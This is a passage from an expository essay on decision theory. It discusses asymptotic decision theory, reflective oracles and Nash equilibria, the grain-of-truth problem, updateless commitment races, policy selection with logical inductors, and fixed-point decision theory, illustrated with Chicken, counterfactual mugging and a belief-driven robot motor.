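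*Where does ADT Go Wrong?* traces a crash like this to the agent's model of its opponent. The agent follows asymptotic decision theory (ADT), which plugs each available strategy into a model of the situation and takes the strategy that scores highest. The post considers three models:

- In the "copy" model, the other driver uses whatever strategy the agent is testing. Going straight scores −10 and swerving 0.
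- In the "delusion" model, the other driver always believes it is facing an ADT agent, so testing a different strategy does not change what it does.
- In the "spoofer" model, the other driver believes it is facing the strategy under test and learns the best reply to it. Going straight scores 1 and swerving −1.

The copy model compares the diagonal values V(q, q), and the delusion model holds p fixed while q varies, as a causal reasoner would. The agent checks each model by plugging in its own program and seeing whether the result matches reality. All three models pass, so the agent picks the most optimistic one, the spoofer, and goes straight, as does its opponent.

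The post suggests checking the model against the strategy that the agent finally chooses. The spoofer model would then fail, because it predicts a payoff of 1 for going straight and the driver gets −10. This is a sensible repair, but it requires the model to be accurate about the strategy it leads the agent to choose. That is a fixed-point condition, and one pass through a list of strategies might not satisfy it.

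### Simulations that never finish

A driver could try to predict the other driver by running the other's program. If both do this, each program simulates a program that is simulating it, and neither ever reaches a decision.

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) shows that unlimited computing power does not solve the problem. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. If both players are deterministic programs that predict each other perfectly, no outcome is possible, because whoever is about to lose would foresee it and switch. An oracle that can tell whether any ordinary program halts does not help, because it can't in general predict programs that consult it.

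Their solution is a "reflective oracle". Like Taylor's conditional oracle, it answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. Each question to the reflective oracle has the form "Does this program return 1 with probability greater than p?" The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random.

A program can ask an oracle whether the program itself returns 1 more than half the time, and then do the opposite of what the answer implies. If the oracle answered yes 60% of the time, the program would return 1 only 40% of the time, so the oracle should always have answered no. The oracle is consistent only if it answers yes exactly half the time.

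In Chicken, each driver needs to ask one question. Fallenstein and colleagues' construction has the driver write a program that returns 1 with probability

1/2 + (value of going straight − value of swerving) / 22

and ask the oracle whether this is more than 1/2. (Dividing by 22, twice the range of the payoffs, keeps the probability between 0 and 1.) The driver goes straight if the answer is yes. If the other driver goes straight with probability s, the difference in value is 1 − 10s, so the answer must be yes when s is below 0.1 and no when it is above. There are three ways for the oracle to be consistent about both drivers:

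| First driver's chance of going straight | Second driver's chance of going straight | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 and −1 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 and 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 each |

These are the Nash equilibria of the game. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind play a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle is reflective about their questions, and that every Nash equilibrium has an oracle that produces it.

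The fixed point is built into the oracle, as with conditional oracles, so the drivers do not have to observe themselves or simulate each other. But which equilibrium they play depends on which oracle they share. Two copies using UDT1.1 would both swerve, but that outcome is not in the table because these drivers follow CDT, so each makes a best reply to the other. A reflective oracle therefore lets them reach a ratifiable outcome without endless simulation, but it gives no reason to expect that outcome to be good.

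### The grain of truth

Players who don't know each other's programs have to learn from experience. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a game forever and always do what is best by their current beliefs. They proved that play approaches a Nash equilibrium if each player's beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they give some positive probability to the policies the others are actually using.

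It is hard to find a set of policies for the players to have beliefs about, because a player's best policy depends on its beliefs about the whole set, but must already be in the set the other players consider. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example that works in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each policy in the set cooperates until a certain round, or forever, but switches permanently to defecting if the opponent defects first. Whatever probabilities a player assigns to these policies, its best policy is also in the set. If we add tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, the best policy may lie outside the set.

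Leike and colleagues use a reflective oracle to define a much larger set, made up of every policy that a program with access to the oracle can compute. It includes all ordinary computable policies and the best policies for players who are uncertain which policy in the set they face. They prove that an ordinary program can approximate one such oracle. The program's guesses eventually settle on the right answers, though nobody can tell how close the current guess is.

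Wyeth and colleagues say the 2016 paper did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which the players know the game. They provide a solution themselves, and are surprised that Bayesian players end up at mixed equilibria when nothing requires the players to randomise.

If the players do not know the game, a grain of truth is not enough. Leike and colleagues describe two Bayesian players in repeated matching pennies. The first endlessly repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always shows heads, so the first wins two-thirds of the rounds. Both could do better, but each began with a strong belief that it would get nothing ever again if it departed from its routine, so neither tries anything else and learns that the belief is wrong.

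Players who use Thompson sampling avoid this trap. Such a player draws a hypothesis at random, using the probabilities it currently assigns, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then draws again. This makes the player explore, and the probability that each player's policy is close to a best reply approaches 1.

The learners need to see what happens when they act, but they do not need to forecast their own choices, because the oracle keeps their beliefs about one another consistent. The results do not settle which equilibrium the learners reach. In the small prisoner's dilemma example, the players may cooperate forever or end up defecting forever. In repeated Chicken, one driver could give way in every round.

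### Whether being updateless settles such conflicts

One reason for optimism is that an updateless agent can choose a policy that rewards others for cooperating. A commenter on *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* describes a proof-based version of UDT that gets the cooperative payoff against itself in the prisoner's dilemma. In Chicken, it goes straight only if it can prove that its opponent will swerve. It finds no such proof when it plays against itself, so both copies swerve.

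The same agent also swerves for a reckless driver who never swerves. The commenter hopes the agent could deter a clever opponent from *becoming* reckless by being willing to crash into anyone who had done so on purpose. Another commenter replies that a human playing against this agent should just go straight. The agent has far more computing power, so it would work out that the human won't swerve, and would swerve itself. The ability to predict is a weakness here because the agent treats its prediction as a fixed fact it must respond to.

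Demski traces the trouble to two conflicting aims. An updateless agent wants to commit itself before anyone else does, so that everyone else has to respond, but it also wants to understand how they will respond. Two such agents end up in "a race to make the most uninformed decision". A policy is also more complicated to choose than an act, and the race leaves less time to choose it. Demski suspects that agents need to learn which equilibrium they are in. Repeated play would let them learn this, but a repeated game has many more equilibria than a game played once, and some of them are very bad.

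In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Martín Soto argues that no rule can remove the conflict. If an agent's act depends on what it learns about the other player, the other player can exploit this by committing first, but if it doesn't, the agent risks a crash. The agent can't avoid this by learning everything and then deciding what to use, because that decision would also depend on what it has learned.

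Yudkowsky objects in a comment that updateless agents never have to stay ignorant, because they can learn anything and then respond as their earlier selves would have wanted. Soto agrees, but points out that the earlier self still had to decide how each response should depend on later information, and agents with different priors will decide differently. In Chicken, one driver may think hardly anyone commits to going straight, while another thinks most people do. Yudkowsky's objection shows that information need not harm an agent by the standards of its own prior, but the drivers need compatible policies, and the objection doesn't show that two priors will lead to them.

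Soto also questions whether highly advanced AI systems would find a way to coordinate. Such systems should be much better than people at any task of fixed difficulty, such as beating a human at Go, but he thinks bargaining is more like playing Go against a copy of oneself, which does not get easier as one improves. His personal estimate is a less than 50% chance that most superintelligent systems could reliably avoid these commitment races and settle on a shared degree of updatelessness, though he allows that they might find many kinds of strategic reasoning safe in practice.

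A commenter on Demski's post suggests that no player of multiplayer games is best, because which one does best depends on who else is playing. Demski accepts that no strategy works against everyone. But he notes that ordinary decision theory can at least identify the best policy given an agent's uncertainty, and he would like an equally satisfying account for agents that are uncertain about one another.

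### Thinking as a kind of observation

An agent that faces no other reasoners can still have trouble if it has to think before it knows its policies' scores. One version of counterfactual mugging replaces the coin with the trillionth digit of pi. Omega asks for $100 if the digit is even and may pay $10,000 if it is odd.

Before doing any calculation, the agent thinks the two cases are equally likely, so it prefers a policy of paying, as it did with the coin. But if it first calculates the digit, finds that it is even, and then uses this result to choose a policy, it will refuse, just as it would if it had watched the coin land before choosing.

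UDT1.1 avoids this for ordinary observations by choosing its policy before it receives any. It cannot do the same for calculations, because it must calculate something to find out which policy is best. If it chooses after very little thought, it relies on poor beliefs, but thinking for longer can make its choice depend on facts that it might have done better not to use.

Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, proposes a compromise based on a logical inductor. This is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by running a market in which simple programs bet on them. Its prices become more accurate the longer it runs. The agent proceeds as follows:

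1. It runs the market for a short time, f(n), where n is the longer time it will eventually have for thinking.
2. Using the early prices, it estimates the expected utility of each policy on a list. A policy here is a program that takes a later state of the market and returns an act.
3. It selects the policy with the highest estimate. Occasionally, at moments the early market cannot predict, it tries another policy instead.
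4. It runs the market up to time n, gives the result to the selected policy and does what the policy says.

The agent can thus use everything it later learns, but only in ways it approved of earlier. It pays Omega as long as the early market has not worked out the digit, even if the market has some information about it. If the early probability of an even digit is h, paying is better whenever $10,000 × (1 − h) exceeds $100 × h, or when h is below about 99%.

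The method also handles Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor has less computing power than the agent. An agent that first simulates the predictor will treat the contents of the opaque box as settled and take both boxes. The predictor can foresee this general tendency without simulating the agent in detail, so it leaves the opaque box empty. Under policy selection, the agent chooses at a stage that the predictor can simulate, and the best policy then is to take only the opaque box.

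In a third problem, a predictor sends the agent a letter demanding $1,000 if either a disaster is coming or the agent would pay on receiving the letter, but not both. Suppose the disaster has a 1% chance. If the agent's policy is to refuse, the letter is terrible news because it arrives only before a disaster, while if the policy is to pay, it arrives only when no disaster is coming. But neither policy changes the chance of disaster, and the policy of paying costs $990 on average. The early market reflects this, so the agent refuses.

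### Where policy selection fails

Demski calls the method a "dirty trick", mainly because nothing determines how long f(n) should be. A shorter time covers more cases like the digit of pi, but leaves more decisions to a market that has barely started. In 2019 he added that logical inductors have almost no guarantees about the quality of their early beliefs. A good early market would at least need accurate estimates of how unreliable its own beliefs were.

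A commenter suggests adding another level, where an even earlier market determines how to use the early market. This gives more protection against learning too much, but gives the least informed stage more control. Another commenter concludes that no general solution is possible, because "too early" just means that the market has not learned enough, and "too late" means that it has learned too much. Choosing the right time would require knowing in advance what the thinking will reveal.

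An earlier proposal failed for a different reason. According to *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors*, its agent ignored evidence about which logical theory it was in. The mistake was to treat this as ignoring the results of computations.

Policy selection also fails in the Troll Bridge problem, whatever f is, as long as f keeps growing. The agent would like to cross a bridge, but a troll blows the bridge up exactly when the agent is exploring. Deliberate crossing is safe. Demski sketches an argument that the agent will nevertheless stop crossing:

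1. Suppose there is a proof that if the agent crosses, the bridge blows up.
2. Once the early market has had time to take the proof into account, it gives crossing a low value. The agent then crosses only when it is exploring.
3. The troll blows up the bridge whenever the agent explores, so if the agent crosses, the bridge blows up.
4. The claim is therefore true if it has a proof, and the agent can prove this much.
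5. By Löb's theorem, the claim has a proof. When the early market finds it, the agent stops crossing except to explore, and then the bridge does blow up.

The agent's belief is self-fulfilling, as in the five-and-ten problem. Exploration solves that problem, but here it only confirms the mistake. Demski had not checked the proof in detail. A commenter doubts it and asks what would happen if a bettor with 90% of the market's money strongly favoured crossing. The reply is that this bettor would immediately lose all its money if prices jump to certainty whenever a proof appears, though a market that adjusts more gradually might behave differently.

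If each player in a prisoner's dilemma cooperates with exactly the probability it expects of its opponent, any shared probability is consistent, including zero. If each cooperates slightly more often than it expects the other to, only full cooperation is consistent. But this isn't an equilibrium, because either player could gain by cooperating slightly less.

A commenter on Soto's post would give up part of the goal by letting agents learn freely from computation while staying updateless about observations. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking, and loses only in problems like the one about pi. Soto replies that the line between the two kinds of information is unclear, and that other agents may not give up the advantage of committing early. Demski still thinks it worthwhile to be updateless about ordinary observations, but is uncomfortable treating the two kinds of information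 so differently. The commenter's compromise seems reasonable for an agent that rarely meets opponents who exploit it, since the agent gives up little and keeps the benefits of thinking.

Policy selection requires good early estimates of what each policy would lead to, which the agent gets partly from the results of policies it has tried. The agent doesn't need to forecast which policy it will choose, and solving an equation would not tell it when to stop thinking.

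### When the world responds to a belief

In the cases so far, the world responded to the agent's policy, but it can also respond to the agent's beliefs. A bank may fail because people expect it to, and a speaker may stumble because she is sure she will. Demski's *FixDT* (2023) sets out a "fixed-point decision theory" for such cases, and credits the name and many of the ideas to Garrabrant.

An agent that started with ordinary probabilities would already be committed to one expectation or the other. In FixDT, it starts with a map b. For each set of probabilities p that the agent might adopt, b(p) gives the probabilities that would be accurate if it did. Where beliefs have no influence, b gives the same answer for every p. The agent must meet two requirements:

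1. Its probabilities must not refute themselves, so b(p) = p.
2. Among all the p that meet this condition, it must adopt one with the highest expected utility.

If b is continuous, Brouwer's theorem guarantees at least one fixed point. There may be none if b has a jump. For example, the statement "the agent's probability for this statement is below 1/2" is true if the agent doubts it and false otherwise, so no probability is accurate.

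Suppose that a robot's motor responds to the robot's probability p that the motor will run, and that it runs with probability

b(p) = 3p² − 2p³.

Setting b(p) equal to p and rearranging gives p(2p − 1)(p − 1) = 0, so the fixed points are 0, 1/2 and 1. If running the motor is worth 10 and leaving it off is worth 0, their expected values are 0, 5 and 10. The robot should therefore choose to believe that the motor will run (p = 1), and that belief makes the motor run.

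FixDT doesn't need a separate category of acts, because acts are just the parts of the world that respond to the agent's beliefs. If a motor copied the robot's probability exactly, every probability p would be a fixed point, and the robot could pick whichever was best.

This applies to a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor fills the box with probability p and the agent one-boxes with the same probability. Every p is consistent and p = 1 is best, so the agent takes one box. The first requirement is therefore weaker than ratifiability. It is only that the agent's expectation be accurate, and one-boxing with certainty meets it without being ratifiable.

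### Which fixed points an agent can learn

An agent that starts near a fixed point may move towards it or away from it. The next table applies b repeatedly, as if the robot kept replacing its probability with the frequency at which the motor had just been running.

| Step | Starting from 0.6 | Starting from 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.648 | 0.352 |
| 2 | 0.716 | 0.284 |
| 3 | 0.803 | 0.197 |
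| 4 | 0.899 | 0.101 |
| 5 | 0.972 | 0.028 |

The slope of b is 6p(1 − p). At p = 1/2 the slope is 1.5, so each step multiplies a small distance from 1/2 by about 1.5, and the point repels. At 0 and 1 the slope is zero, so each step shrinks a small distance almost to nothing, and both points attract.

This matters because the robot has to learn b, and it can observe only whether the motor runs, not the probability that it will. In *FixDT*, the robot's overall map is a weighted mixture of hypotheses, each itself a map. A hypothesis gains weight if it was pushing the robot's probability towards what then happened, and loses weight if it was pushing the other way.

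Experience supports beliefs in attracting fixed points and undermines beliefs in repelling ones. If the robot has settled on p = 0.9, the motor runs 97.2% of the time, so hypotheses that push p towards 1 gain weight. If the robot has settled on p = 0.55, the motor runs about 57.5% of the time, so a hypothesis that pushes p back towards 1/2 loses weight, even though 1/2 is a fixed point.

Even an attracting point can be out of reach if the robot never gets near it. At a fixed point the true map pushes in no direction, so the robot has no occasion to reward it. *FixDT* describes a rival hypothesis that drags every probability halfway to a bad fixed point. If the bad point is 0, the rival map is p/2. When the true map has weight w, the only consistent probability apart from 0 must satisfy

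w(3p − 2p²) + (1 − w)/2 = 1.

The largest value of 3p − 2p² is 9/8, so this has no solution if w is below 0.8. Once the rival has more than 20% of the weight, the robot can consistently believe only that the motor will stay off. The motor does stay off, as both hypotheses predict, so the rival's weight never falls and the robot, like the driver who always takes the first exit, never finds out what it has missed.

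A reviewer of the post sketches a model in which the robot does learn. There are two systems, each with two positions. The robot controls one, the other is a fair coin, and the robot doesn't know which is which. A controlled system takes a given position with probability ½ + ½∛(2x − 1), where x is the robot's probability for that position. With no evidence yet, the robot's mixture of the two hypotheses gives

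x = ½ × [½ + ½∛(2x − 1)] + ½ × ½,

which has solutions at 1/2 and at about 0.32 and 0.68. The robot adopts 0.68 for the position it prefers in each system. If the first system then favours that position while the second looks like a coin, the robot gives more weight to the hypothesis that it controls the first, and its probability there can rise towards 1.

If the controlled system responded according to the cube of 2x − 1 instead of its cube root, 0 and 1 would still be fixed points of the response, but they would repel. The mixture would have only one solution, x = 1/2, so the robot would have nothing to choose between. The reviewer sees no harm in limiting agents to attracting points. *FixDT* raises the concern that an attracting point can be terrible and a repelling one wonderful.

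A designer could build "friendly actuators" that shift the robot's probabilities towards success before acting on them, so that good outcomes become attractors. But the more the actuators shift the probabilities, the more of the deciding they do. At the extreme, they would choose the best act, as in ordinary decision theory.

The agent could also bias its own beliefs. *FixDT* describes a news network that forecasts bank runs. There are always about 5% more runs than it forecasts, so a forecast of 100 leads to 105, a corrected forecast of 105 leads to about 110, and each honest correction raises the number again. If the network cuts its forecasts by 10% to calm people down, they are no longer honest probabilities, and viewers may learn to add the 10% back.

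Once a FixDT agent knows b, it only has to solve b(p) = p and compare the solutions, without observing its own deliberation. Each solution includes probabilities for the agent's own acts, which Levi thought a deliberating agent should not have. A FixDT agent decides by adopting these probabilities, so they do not compete with the decision. To learn b, however, the agent must observe how its own motors respond to what it expects of them.
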